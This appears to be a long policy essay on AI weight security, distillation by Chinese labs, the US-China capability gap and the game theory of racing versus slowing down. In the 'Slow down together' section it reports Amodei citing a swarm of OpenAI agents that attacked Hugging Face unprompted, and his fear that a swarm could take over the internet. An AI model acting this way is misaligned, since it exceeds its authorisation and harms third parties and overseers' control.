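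Three days later, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that it directs agencies to guard frontier models, and the data centres that power them, from foreign adversaries. Bluhm (2026) writes in *NSPM-11 Elevates AI Security from Best Practice to National Security Requirement* that one section calls for protecting advanced AI systems, including against distillation. He writes for a company that sells AI security products, so his view that the memorandum makes such protection a firm requirement warrants some caution. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to cabinet secretaries and the heads of agencies such as the CIA and FBI. They have to follow it, but instructions to them do not make private labs subject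 to SL5.

The memorandum also gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their buying procedures so they can adopt advanced models rapidly, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* explains. Senator Elizabeth Warren has demanded hearings on whether the rush leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Faster adoption could put more copies of the weights in more places, though some of those would be classified networks with better security than the labs have.

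Otherwise the government has mostly offered advice. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned labs about Chinese companies copying their models' abilities, and recommended better detection and more information sharing (MeriTalk, *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*). In July, former officials had told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies were not keeping up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

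Nevo went considerably further, asking for the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems four times a year, using a foreign state's methods, and to make the owners fix the weaknesses they found. He also wanted the government to release some of its tamper-resistance technology and to change employment law so that labs could vet staff more thoroughly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers a precedent for such vetting. Labs cannot buy these measures, and work on them could begin before anyone decided whether to build the expensive data centres.

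The government might also be able to compel the labs to act through the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive branch make companies accept contracts that national defence requires and lets the President control the distribution of essential supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the government could use the Act to concentrate AGI development in one project. By taking most of the necessary computing power, it could in effect ban frontier training elsewhere without formally nationalising any company. She writes that a literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. A milder use would be to make manufacturers prioritise orders for secure chips and other equipment, though this would not speed up chip design.

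### One project or several?

A security expert told Aschenbrenner that China could probably steal AGI weights even after an all-out private effort to protect them, if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project could bring the risk below 10%. The estimate is anonymous and has no published calculation, but the reasoning is plausible. A government can vet people more deeply than a company can, imprison them for leaks, and draw on intelligence agencies that know how foreign spies operate because they spy too. However, the US government's own security record is mixed, as the theft of 22 million personnel records shows.

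Merging the labs would also leave fewer targets. In the earlier example of four labs that are each 90% safe, a single project would be safer if its risk of theft were below 34%, or below 23% if half of each lab's risk came from a common flaw. It could also use one set of suppliers and trusted software, and put its best security staff in one place.

But an official American project would be a more tempting target. Its pooled computing power would probably produce a better model than any one lab could, so a single theft would be worth more. Participants in an online discussion also pointed out that such a project could lead China to take AGI seriously before the project's defences were ready.

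The project might also grow. One participant imagined the government replacing three labs of 100 employees each with a project of 1,000 people because it wants to beat China. If each person with access to the weights has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of helping a foreign intelligence service, the chance that at least one does so is about 26% a year when all 300 lab employees have access, and about 63% when all 1,000 project employees do. If only 30 of the 1,000 had access, the chance would be about 3%, the same as for three separate labs that each gave access to ten people.

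Much of the gain from merging therefore depends on rules that separate labs could also adopt if someone required them to. Moving people, weights and software from several companies into one organisation would also take months, and the weights would be harder to guard in transit. If the government waited until a lab was about to automate AI research, the merger would take place just when China had most reason to strike.

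## How else can a rival close the gap?

China's best models are about half a year behind America's, and nobody has shown that China stole frontier weights to get there. Its companies have kept up in other ways. A rival can learn the leader's methods, train on its models' answers, do its own research, hire the leader's staff, download open-weight models, and buy or rent chips. Most of these would still work if American labs secured their weights completely.

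### The methods behind the model

An algorithmic insight might be a better model design, a way to clean training data, or a trick that makes a finished model cheaper to run. For their RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists, most of them in security, and identified 44 ways to obtain such insights. They then extended RAND's five security levels for weights to cover insights as well. To keep an insight from a given class of attacker, a lab first has to protect its weights against that class, partly because weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, and then add further measures.

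Most of the extra measures concern people, because the know-how is spread among many of them. An insight can also be small enough to pass on easily. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that even one as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. The experts rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

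RAND's main remedy is to divide the research into compartments so that nobody knows all of it. At the fourth security level, the lab also reviews employees' social media posts and restricts their foreign travel. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments or work on the insights remotely, and staff might have to live on site. Even then, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that isolating insights completely is "extremely difficult, possibly even infeasible".

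In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner estimates that American labs' secrets, if kept, could easily be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. RAND's figures make it possible to convert this into time. Better methods have been cutting the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, while the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold. Together, these amount to a 15-fold increase each year, so an advantage equal to *k* times the compute is worth about

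12 × ln *k* / ln 15 months.

That gives 10 months for a tenfold advantage and 20 months for a hundredfold one. If Aschenbrenner is right, keeping the secrets would by itself provide most of the one to two years he wants for safety work.

His estimate was a forecast, and it depended on American labs pulling far ahead once they stopped publishing their methods. He also predicted in 2024 that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. China soon had one of the breakthroughs he had in mind, reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem in many steps before answering. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, in January 2025. *How far behind are open models?* uses this example to explain how to measure a gap.

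However, a rival catching up quickly does not prove that there was a leak. Epoch AI notes that several labs produced reasoning models within months of o1. It also cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Once a lab has shown that something works, others know it is worth trying. Security can't keep them from learning this unless the lab also hides the product.

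Aschenbrenner still thinks labs can protect their secrets. He estimates that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the key details of a given breakthrough, even if many more know the basic idea, so the lab could vet and monitor those few closely. He compares labs to quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though someone could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation.

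Trading firms show that a company can keep valuable ideas from its competitors, but they rarely have to keep them from a state that has made stealing them a top priority. Labs were also far from his ideal in 2024, when by his own account thousands of people had access to the most important secrets. Some of that access is hard to remove because a lab can't use many techniques without sharing them with the engineers who apply them.

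A stolen method is less immediately useful than a stolen model, because the thief still needs chips, data and engineers to use it. Some methods also lose their value within weeks, as others discover them independently. But a method that keeps its value can improve every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training models on human ratings of their answers. A lab that had stolen this technique before it was published could have made every language model it built afterwards much more useful.

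### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to predict them. Its model learns most from answers that include the reasoning. The developer never has the stronger model's weights, so securing them does not prevent distillation.

Distillation can work very well on narrow skills. Epoch AI reports results for smaller Qwen models, made by Alibaba, that were trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. R1 scored 97.3% on a test of mathematics and 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 94.3% and 62.1% after this training, and one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9% and 33.8%. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of R1's output are enough for this kind of training. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broader range of abilities, distillation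 reduces the compute a lab needs several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not eliminate it.

The American government goes further. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September warning to labs, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say it makes development much faster and cheaper. They also call DeepSeek's claimed training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it excludes the cost of data obtained this way. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI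 Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports the further claim that distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones.

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. But scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, which may differ from how much the data helped them.

Some details in the advisory are also hard to reconcile with model release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek had published the first versions of R1 and V3 by January 2025, but GPT-5 came out that August and Sonnet 4.5 in late September. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed only to later versions, such as V3.2 in December.

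The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. scaling01 notes that Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and the Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic suspended access to it for part of that time. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert concludes from the timing that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher, though it could help later models. Such timing errors make the advisory a poor guide to which models benefited and by how much, but they don't undermine the claim that the companies distilled American models, for which the labs have their own records.

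Lambert, an American researcher who helps build open models, is one of the better-informed sceptics, though people in his position have an interest in keeping distillation legal. He had already examined the figures Anthropic published in February for three of the companies, which showed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. He called DeepSeek's share negligible. But if DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as he assumed for the others, it would have collected roughly 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, nearly the amount Epoch AI considers enough to transfer R1's reasoning.

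The scale has since grown. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic told a Senate committee in June that Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. 80,000 Hours cites a later Anthropic figure of more than 151 million messages in three months.

The sceptics mainly argue that labs now depend more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever worked. The attempts have to be the model's own, so a lab cannot get them from Claude, and generating them takes most of the compute. Imitation can still give a model a start in a new area, but Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks it is far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

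Imitation also becomes less reliable on long tasks, as *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out. The student model has seen only the situations its teacher encountered, so one mistake can put it in an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more mistakes. If it had a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it would complete 10 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. American labs also hide much of their models' reasoning, which would be the most valuable part to copy. They can make the rest less useful to suspected copiers by varying the answers they give them or switching them to a weaker model, two of the measures described in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

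A more political response, from Fudan University (2026), presents the American campaign against distillation as an effort to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, in line with American interests. American companies also train on the outputs of other companies' models. Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's outputs to train xAI's models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American lab that used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. That was lawful because Moonshot publishes the model openly, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit competitors from using their outputs this way.

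### Can a distilled model overtake its source?

A model trained only to imitate another has little chance of surpassing it, but Chinese labs do more than imitate. They can train a model to code using one model's outputs and to do mathematics using another's, then improve it with reinforcement learning. A model can also overtake a particular model it learned from. Interconnects points out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was at one time ahead of the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus.

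Overtaking the country that trains the teacher models is much harder, because those models keep improving. Suppose American labs release a better model every three months, and a rival takes three months to distil each one into a copy that matches an American model two months older than its teacher. Each copy would be five months behind when it was ready, and the rival would fall eight months behind before finishing the next. A lab that relied on distillation could therefore stay close to the frontier indefinitely but never reach it. According to Epoch AI's analysis, only a lab's own innovations give it a chance of overtaking the leader, though catching up first makes that easier.

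China may only want to follow the US for now. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China accepts a lag in models for about ten years while it builds up its chip industry, and relies on being better at applying AI. This is an outsider's reading of Chinese policy, but distillation would suit such a strategy well.

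A follower of this kind also depends on the leader to release its models. If American labs kept their best models for internal use, the follower could not copy those models' answers.

### Research, hiring, open models and chips

From computing power alone, 80,000 Hours would expect China to lag by 13 months, but the actual lag is six and a half. If the Institute for Progress is right that distillation closes half the gap, distillation explains the entire difference, and Chinese research, hiring and leaked methods explain none of it. These could still matter without narrowing the gap if the United States gains as much from them. More likely, the estimate for distillation is somewhat too high.

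**Research.** Chinese labs do a lot of original work. DeepSeek invented and published methods that make models cheaper to train and run. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Ordinary progress in methods over the four months between the two models would explain only a small part of that difference. MiniMax and Zhipu also use more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they probably wouldn't do if they could copy everything they needed. But American labs can run more experiments, so Epoch AI does not expect Chinese labs to innovate faster overall.

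A rival can hire researchers from a leading lab, who bring years of experience, including knowledge of what failed. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing number stay there to work. Those who stay probably help China more than recruiting from American labs does. Epoch AI finds that most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions remain there, and that a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around twice as much as one at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. A few senior recruits could still matter a great deal, but nobody has measured their effect.

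**Open-weight models.** American open-weight releases probably explain little of China's recent progress, because the best American models are closed. Chinese labs can build on one another's open models, but so can everyone else. If developers in both countries benefit equally, open models do not change the gap between the countries, but they do make the leading models less exclusive.

**Chips.** China needs computing power for all of these methods, including distillation. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that export controls hamper a country's AI industry as a whole more than any single training run, so a country short of chips can still train a few excellent models. AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* estimates that Chinese companies pay about 60% more for computing power than they would without the controls. If American chips make up two-thirds of China's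 AI compute by the end of 2027, as 80,000 Hours expects, losing them all would reduce that compute to a third. By the earlier formula, this would set China back about five months, nearly as much time as distillation is supposed to gain it.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that cutting off distillation would cause a "temporary setback", mostly for independent labs, because large companies such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data. A crackdown would provide the best test of the competing estimates. If American labs blocked most copying while China's chip supply stayed the same, the Institute for Progress's estimate implies that the gap would grow towards 13 months, while the sceptics' estimates imply that it would grow only a little. But the United States is tightening limits on both copying and chips at the same time, so the two effects will be hard to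 separate.

### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the gap range from under two months to about seven months, mainly because they use different tests. The table gives backward-looking gaps, meaning how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best one.

| Source | What it compares | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | American and Chinese models, Epoch's index | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
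| Epoch AI | Closed and open-weight models, Epoch's index | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, Epoch's index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | About 1.5 months |
| 80,000 Hours | American and Chinese models, dozens of tests | Late 2026 | About 6.5 months |

Epoch's index estimates how difficult each test is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones, then gives each model the score that best predicts its results. The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average, and tasks for AI agents and short coding problems make up 58% of it. scaling01 considers the Artificial Analysis index a measure of everyday usefulness and trusts Epoch's more for general ability.

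How Kimi K3 compares with rival models depends heavily on the choice of tests. Moonshot itself selected 35 tests, and K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. None of the 35 covered hacking, biology or advanced mathematics. When Epoch AI tested K3 on very difficult mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

A follower may need longer to reach the leader's present level. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models 8 points behind the best closed ones on its index. scaling01 estimates that Moonshot and Z.AI have been improving by about 14 and 16 points a year, so they would need six to seven months to gain 8 points. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 expects the two companies to match it around the end of that year if their trends continue. On the trend for Chinese models as a whole, the match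 would come in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement.

It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that the time open models take to match the first closed model of a generation has halved with each new generation. By then, the leading labs have moved on to newer models. Epoch AI's index shows a fairly constant lag, and Epoch AI quotes Zhipu's chief executive as saying that the gap may be widening.

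These figures compare models that the public can test or that developers have announced, but a thief could steal newer ones. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, so the United States probably has a somewhat longer lead inside its labs than the table shows.

### Does a short lead make weight security less important?

A short lead seems at first to make weight security less valuable. In the earlier worked example, a thief ended up three months behind, so a country that is already six and a half months behind would gain only three and a half months from the theft. For today's models, a rival might get much the same thing by waiting. If open-weight models stay about four months behind the frontier, even a state with no AI industry can soon get for free most of what it would have stolen.

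The benefit of securing the weights also depends on what other ways a rival has to catch up, since it will use the best one available. The next table combines the thief's three-month gap with the figures from 80,000 Hours. It assumes that a rival able to steal weights does so often enough to stay three months behind.

| | The rival can steal weights | The rival cannot steal weights |
|---|---|---|
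| It can distil | 3 months behind | 6.5 months behind |
| It cannot distil | 3 months behind | 13 months behind |

Securing the weights adds three and a half months to the lead if distillation still works, and ten months if it no longer does. Stopping distillation alone adds nothing, because the rival steals the weights instead. If the sceptics are right and a rival without distillation would be perhaps only eight months behind, weight security would add five months instead of ten.

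A short lead is therefore a good reason to secure methods and outputs as well as weights, but a weaker reason to neglect the weights, because rivals may not always be able to catch up in other ways. Aschenbrenner most fears the theft of an automated AI researcher, which a lab could profitably keep to itself. Rivals could not distil it without access to its answers, and there might be no open-weight equivalent for some time. Stealing the weights could then save a rival far more than a few months, especially if the model was accelerating research. Labs need years to build the security that would stop such a theft, so they would have to start while losing a model would still do them little harm.

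## If the weights cannot be secured, is there still a case for racing?

American labs may well build an automated AI researcher a year or more before they can protect it from China. The leading country could then still reach AGI first, but it would have to expect its rival to have the same model soon afterwards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this makes winning the race less valuable. Advocates of racing have several answers, and critics who reject them still have to say what the leading country should do instead.

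### A smaller prize

A decisive strategic advantage probably requires a large lead, and the two philosophers doubt that a leader could keep one. They write that labs cannot currently stop a state from stealing a model and will not fix this within a few months. A competitor with the skill to run and improve what it stole could therefore always catch up. A competitor that feared defeat might also sabotage or even bomb the leader's data centres. Even without theft, catching up may be easier than leading, because extra computing power and data bring smaller and smaller gains at the frontier.

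They show the effect of their arguments by revising the payoffs of the racing game step by step.

| What the payoffs take into account | Racing alone | Both hold back | Both race | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| The dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubts about a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The benefits of deterrence and cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

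The payoff from a mutual race falls from 2 to 1 because haste makes several disasters more likely, including loss of control over AI, misuse by whoever controls it, and a preventive war. Haste also weakens safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities also do little good if competition keeps a lab from stopping when it finds one.

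The value of racing alone then falls from 4 to 3 because of theft and the other doubts about keeping a lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the best one whatever the other country does. But racing is still never the worse choice, since it ties with restraint if the other country holds back and beats it if the other country races. If the other country holds back, restraint is strictly better only in the last row, where they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5.

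Their argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, and they say none of their doubts about a decisive advantage is conclusive. They acknowledge that labs might learn to stop state hackers with AI's help, if AI turns out to help defenders more than attackers. They also acknowledge that an intelligence explosion could quickly give one country a large lead. They answer that such rapid progress would make people more likely to lose control of the leading systems, in which case no country would have a decisive advantage. That won't persuade someone who thinks the control problem is manageable.

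### How likely would theft have to be?

The third row combines theft with several other doubts. To see what theft does by itself, start from the second row, where racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. Suppose there is a probability *q* that the rival steals the lone racer's model and turns its win into a mutual race. Racing alone is then worth

4 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* = 4 − 3*q*.

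This is more than the 3 points from mutual restraint only if *q* is below 1/3. At exactly 1/3, racing alone is worth 3, so a one-in-three chance of theft would be enough to justify the cut that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make. In general, the threshold is

(racing alone − mutual restraint) / (racing alone − mutual racing).

The four labs in the earlier example, each 90% safe, had a 34% chance of losing at least one model, which is already slightly above a third. But not every theft would turn a win into a mutual race. A rival that stole a model two years before AGI might fall well behind again before AGI arrived, so *q* is lower than the chance of any theft.

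The threshold is less reliable than it looks, because the order of the payoffs does not determine it. Every set of payoffs in the next table has the same order.

| What the country believes | Racing alone | Both hold back | Both race | Racing alone is better if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mutual race is only moderately bad | 4 | 3 | 2 | 50% |
| A mutual race is dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
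| Winning alone would be an enormous gain | 10 | 3 | 1 | 78% |
| A mutual race could end in catastrophe | 4 | 3 | −5 | 11% |

Two people who agree about how secure the labs are can still disagree about racing because they value the outcomes differently. Someone who expects AGI to settle the balance of power permanently might favor racing despite a 75% chance of theft, while someone who mainly fears a reckless race between two countries with the same model might oppose it even at 20%.

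When the risk of theft is above the threshold, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but would race if it expected the other to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a trust dilemma by making cooperation more valuable, but a high enough risk of theft produces one without that change. In both cases, racing is still the best response to a rival that races, because a mutual race is worth 1 and holding back alone is worth 0.

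How much trust would a country need before it held back? If *p* is the probability that the other side will also hold back, restraint is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth *p* × (4 − 3*q*) + (1 − *p*). Restraint comes out ahead only when

*p* × *q* > 1/3.

If the weights had an even chance of being stolen, a country would have to be more than two-thirds sure that the other would hold back in order to hold back itself. If theft were certain, being one-third sure would be enough. If the weights were perfectly safe, no amount of trust would be enough, because a country that raced alone would keep its prize.

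If China raced while the United States held back, American spies could also try to steal the Chinese model. If they succeeded as often as Chinese spies would, holding back alone would be worth *q* instead of 0. With an even chance of theft, the trust required would then fall from two-thirds to a half.

All this assumes that a mutual race is better than letting the rival win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it might not be, since a race could end in human extinction, which may be much worse than domination by an adversary. In that case, the best response to a rival that races would be to hold back. Much of the disagreement about racing is about this comparison, which better security doesn't settle.

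### Could racing pay anyway?

Someone who wants to race can reply that the United States would still have an advantage after a theft, because it has far more chips to run the same model. A mutual race in which it had most of the computing power might be worth 2 to it instead of 1, which would raise the threshold from a third to a half. If it were worth 3 or more, theft would never make racing alone worse than restraint.

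This reply works as long as the rival stays short of chips and this slows it down. In the worked example, the leader took 18 months after a theft to regain its lead over a rival half as fast, and never regained it over one that was equally fast. Chinese labs have roughly kept pace since 2023. Anthropic is more hopeful, and thinks the main task for democracies is to avoid squandering their lead in compute. However, American policy does not consistently protect that lead. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that President Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, which Beijing has avoided to develop its own industry. His administration has also held back from harsher measures against smuggling through Southeast Asia.

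A related reply is that even if both countries have the same models, the one that puts them to use faster will stay ahead. It is unclear whether that would be the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on Ding and Dafoe's view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. As long as progress in robotics is slow, better software may not speed up weapons production much. Bauschard complains that talk of an AI race treats models as decisive and neglects manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics. A country with strong factories could get more military use out of a stolen model than the country that developed it. China may be counting on such an advantage, if Astral Codex Ten is right that it hopes to win by applying AI better.

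Another reply is that even a small lead is better than none. In the *The Free World Must Prevail* section of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". But he adds there that the risks are greatest when both sides are locked in a tight race, and a sprint that ends in theft produces a tight race. If the rival regularly steals the weights, sprinting would not give the leader any more months for safety work, and each month would bring more new capabilities to make safe.

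A small lead can still protect a country from falling behind, and a state whose models were about as good as its rival's would be hard to dominate. But the state could achieve this by matching its rival's pace, without rushing ahead, so this is a better argument for keeping up than for racing.

The hardest reply to dismiss is that China may build AGI whatever the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will. They consider such certainty unrealistic and warn that a country that starts racing may convince its rival to do the same. As evidence that no race was under way in 2025, they cited relatively low government investment in frontier AI, the continued movement of researchers between countries, and labs' publication of many of their best models. That evidence is now dated, and in September 2026 Trump rejected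 calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

Even so, when China gets AGI depends partly on what American labs do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind another. The labs distil American models, reuse methods that American labs have already tested, and buy training data for a fraction of what it cost a few months earlier. The article estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without such help. If theft brought them to within three months of American labs, China would have AGI about ten months earlier than it would on its own.

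Faster American development with weak security would therefore speed up China's progress to AGI as well as America's. American restraint could delay China's AGI, though it would not prevent it forever. Concern about China is a strong reason to secure the weights, but a weaker reason to race before they are secure.

### Press on or wait

Aschenbrenner warns in *Situational Awareness* that if the leading country were close to superintelligence but lacked good security, it would have to either press on or wait until its security improved. He wants a crash security programme so that the country never has to make that choice.

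Racing with unsecured weights looks worse when more than two countries are involved. Russia, Iran and North Korea also have capable hackers, and Aschenbrenner expects them to exploit weak security too, but a two-player game leaves them out. The leader might be able to tolerate one more superintelligent power but not five, and countries without much computing power could still misuse a single stolen copy of the weights.

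Waiting means delaying the most dangerous models until the lab can protect them. Suppose the United States starts six and a half months ahead and stops completely, while China advances at a fraction *r* of the usual American pace. The lead after *t* months is

6.5 − *r* × *t*.

If continuing to race would end in a theft that left a lead of three months, waiting preserves a longer lead only while *r* × *t* is less than 3.5. The limit on the wait is therefore 3.5 months against a rival at full speed, 7 months against one at half speed, and 14 months against one at quarter speed.

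If OpenAI met its target of automating AI research by March 2028, and the SL5 option became available only at the end of that year, labs would need another six months to implement it, so SL5 would arrive about 15 months after automated AI research. A country with a 12-month lead over a rival progressing at half speed could wait 18 months, but the United States does not appear to have such a lead. A shorter wait could still cover part of the gap. Labs could continue less dangerous research in the meantime, and a few months might be enough to set up a small secure site for the most dangerous model.

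The kind of delay also matters. ChinaTalk considers a policy in which labs keep building models but test them longer before release. If Chinese labs gain about six months by following American releases, a six-month delay would take away roughly that much, so the real gap might hold steady or even grow.

This reasoning works for distillation, which needs access to a model's answers, but not for theft. If a lab withheld a model for six months, its servers would hold something much better than anything a rival could use openly, giving the rival more reason to break in. When security is poor, delaying training is safer because there is no new model to steal, though the lab gives up more of its lead.

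### Slow down together

A slowdown hurts the leader less if others slow down too. The best-known recent proposal for one is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Amodei (2026), the head of a leading lab, calls for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

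Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

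That extra year or two is about as long as the likely gap between automated AI research and SL5. Amodei wants the time mainly to understand and test models, but labs could also use it to secure their weights.

According to Kumari, he accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting that lead "as large as possible", to give democracies room to slow down. He therefore supports stronger protection against model theft, limits on chip exports and measures against unauthorised distillation, as summarised in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These policies would also help Anthropic commercially by holding back its Chinese competitors.

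The American lead is small compared with the time Amodei wants. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half months, and ChinaTalk would add about two months for models that American labs have built but not yet released. If the United States delayed by a year and China carried on at full pace, a lead of six and a half months would become a deficit of five and a half. For the United States to keep any lead, China would have to slow to about half its present pace.

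China's AI progress might slow considerably if the United States slowed down, because Chinese labs would have less to copy. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the relevant gap is the one that would exist after an American slowdown. They divide China's capabilities into those it develops itself and those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, spying and other means.

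ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American labs' computing power would take away a substantial part of their lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute, so losing a share of it sets a lab back less than one might expect. For the same reason, compute limits do little to slow progress. At a little over three months of progress per doubling of compute, halving the labs' compute would delay them by about three months. Delaying them by a year would require cutting their compute about thirteenfold, which is nearly all of the estimated 16-fold American advantage. Limits on using AI to do AI research, which ChinaTalk also considers, might slow progress more.

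Milder rules would slow the United States much less. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete measures safety advocates are asking for might slow it by 1–2%, which is very little compared with a tenfold advantage in compute. But rules that slow development so little would not give labs the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

A leader that slows down alone needs good security more than one that keeps racing, because a rival that steals its model need not slow down too. Suppose the leader works at half speed and its rival starts using a stolen model that is three months old. In those three months, the leader has made only a month and a half's worth of normal progress, so a rival working at full speed would overtake it three months later. A country with poor security could therefore give up a lot by slowing down alone, even though it would lose most of its lead to theft anyway.

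An agreement with China would remove part of this danger, but neither government has accepted Amodei's plan. TechRadar reports that he considers a global agreement on the pace of AI unlikely. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that other American AI chiefs supported him but Trump refused. He also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. That objection is easy to understand, because Amodei's demands on chips mean the United States would be asking China to slow down while working to keep it behind.

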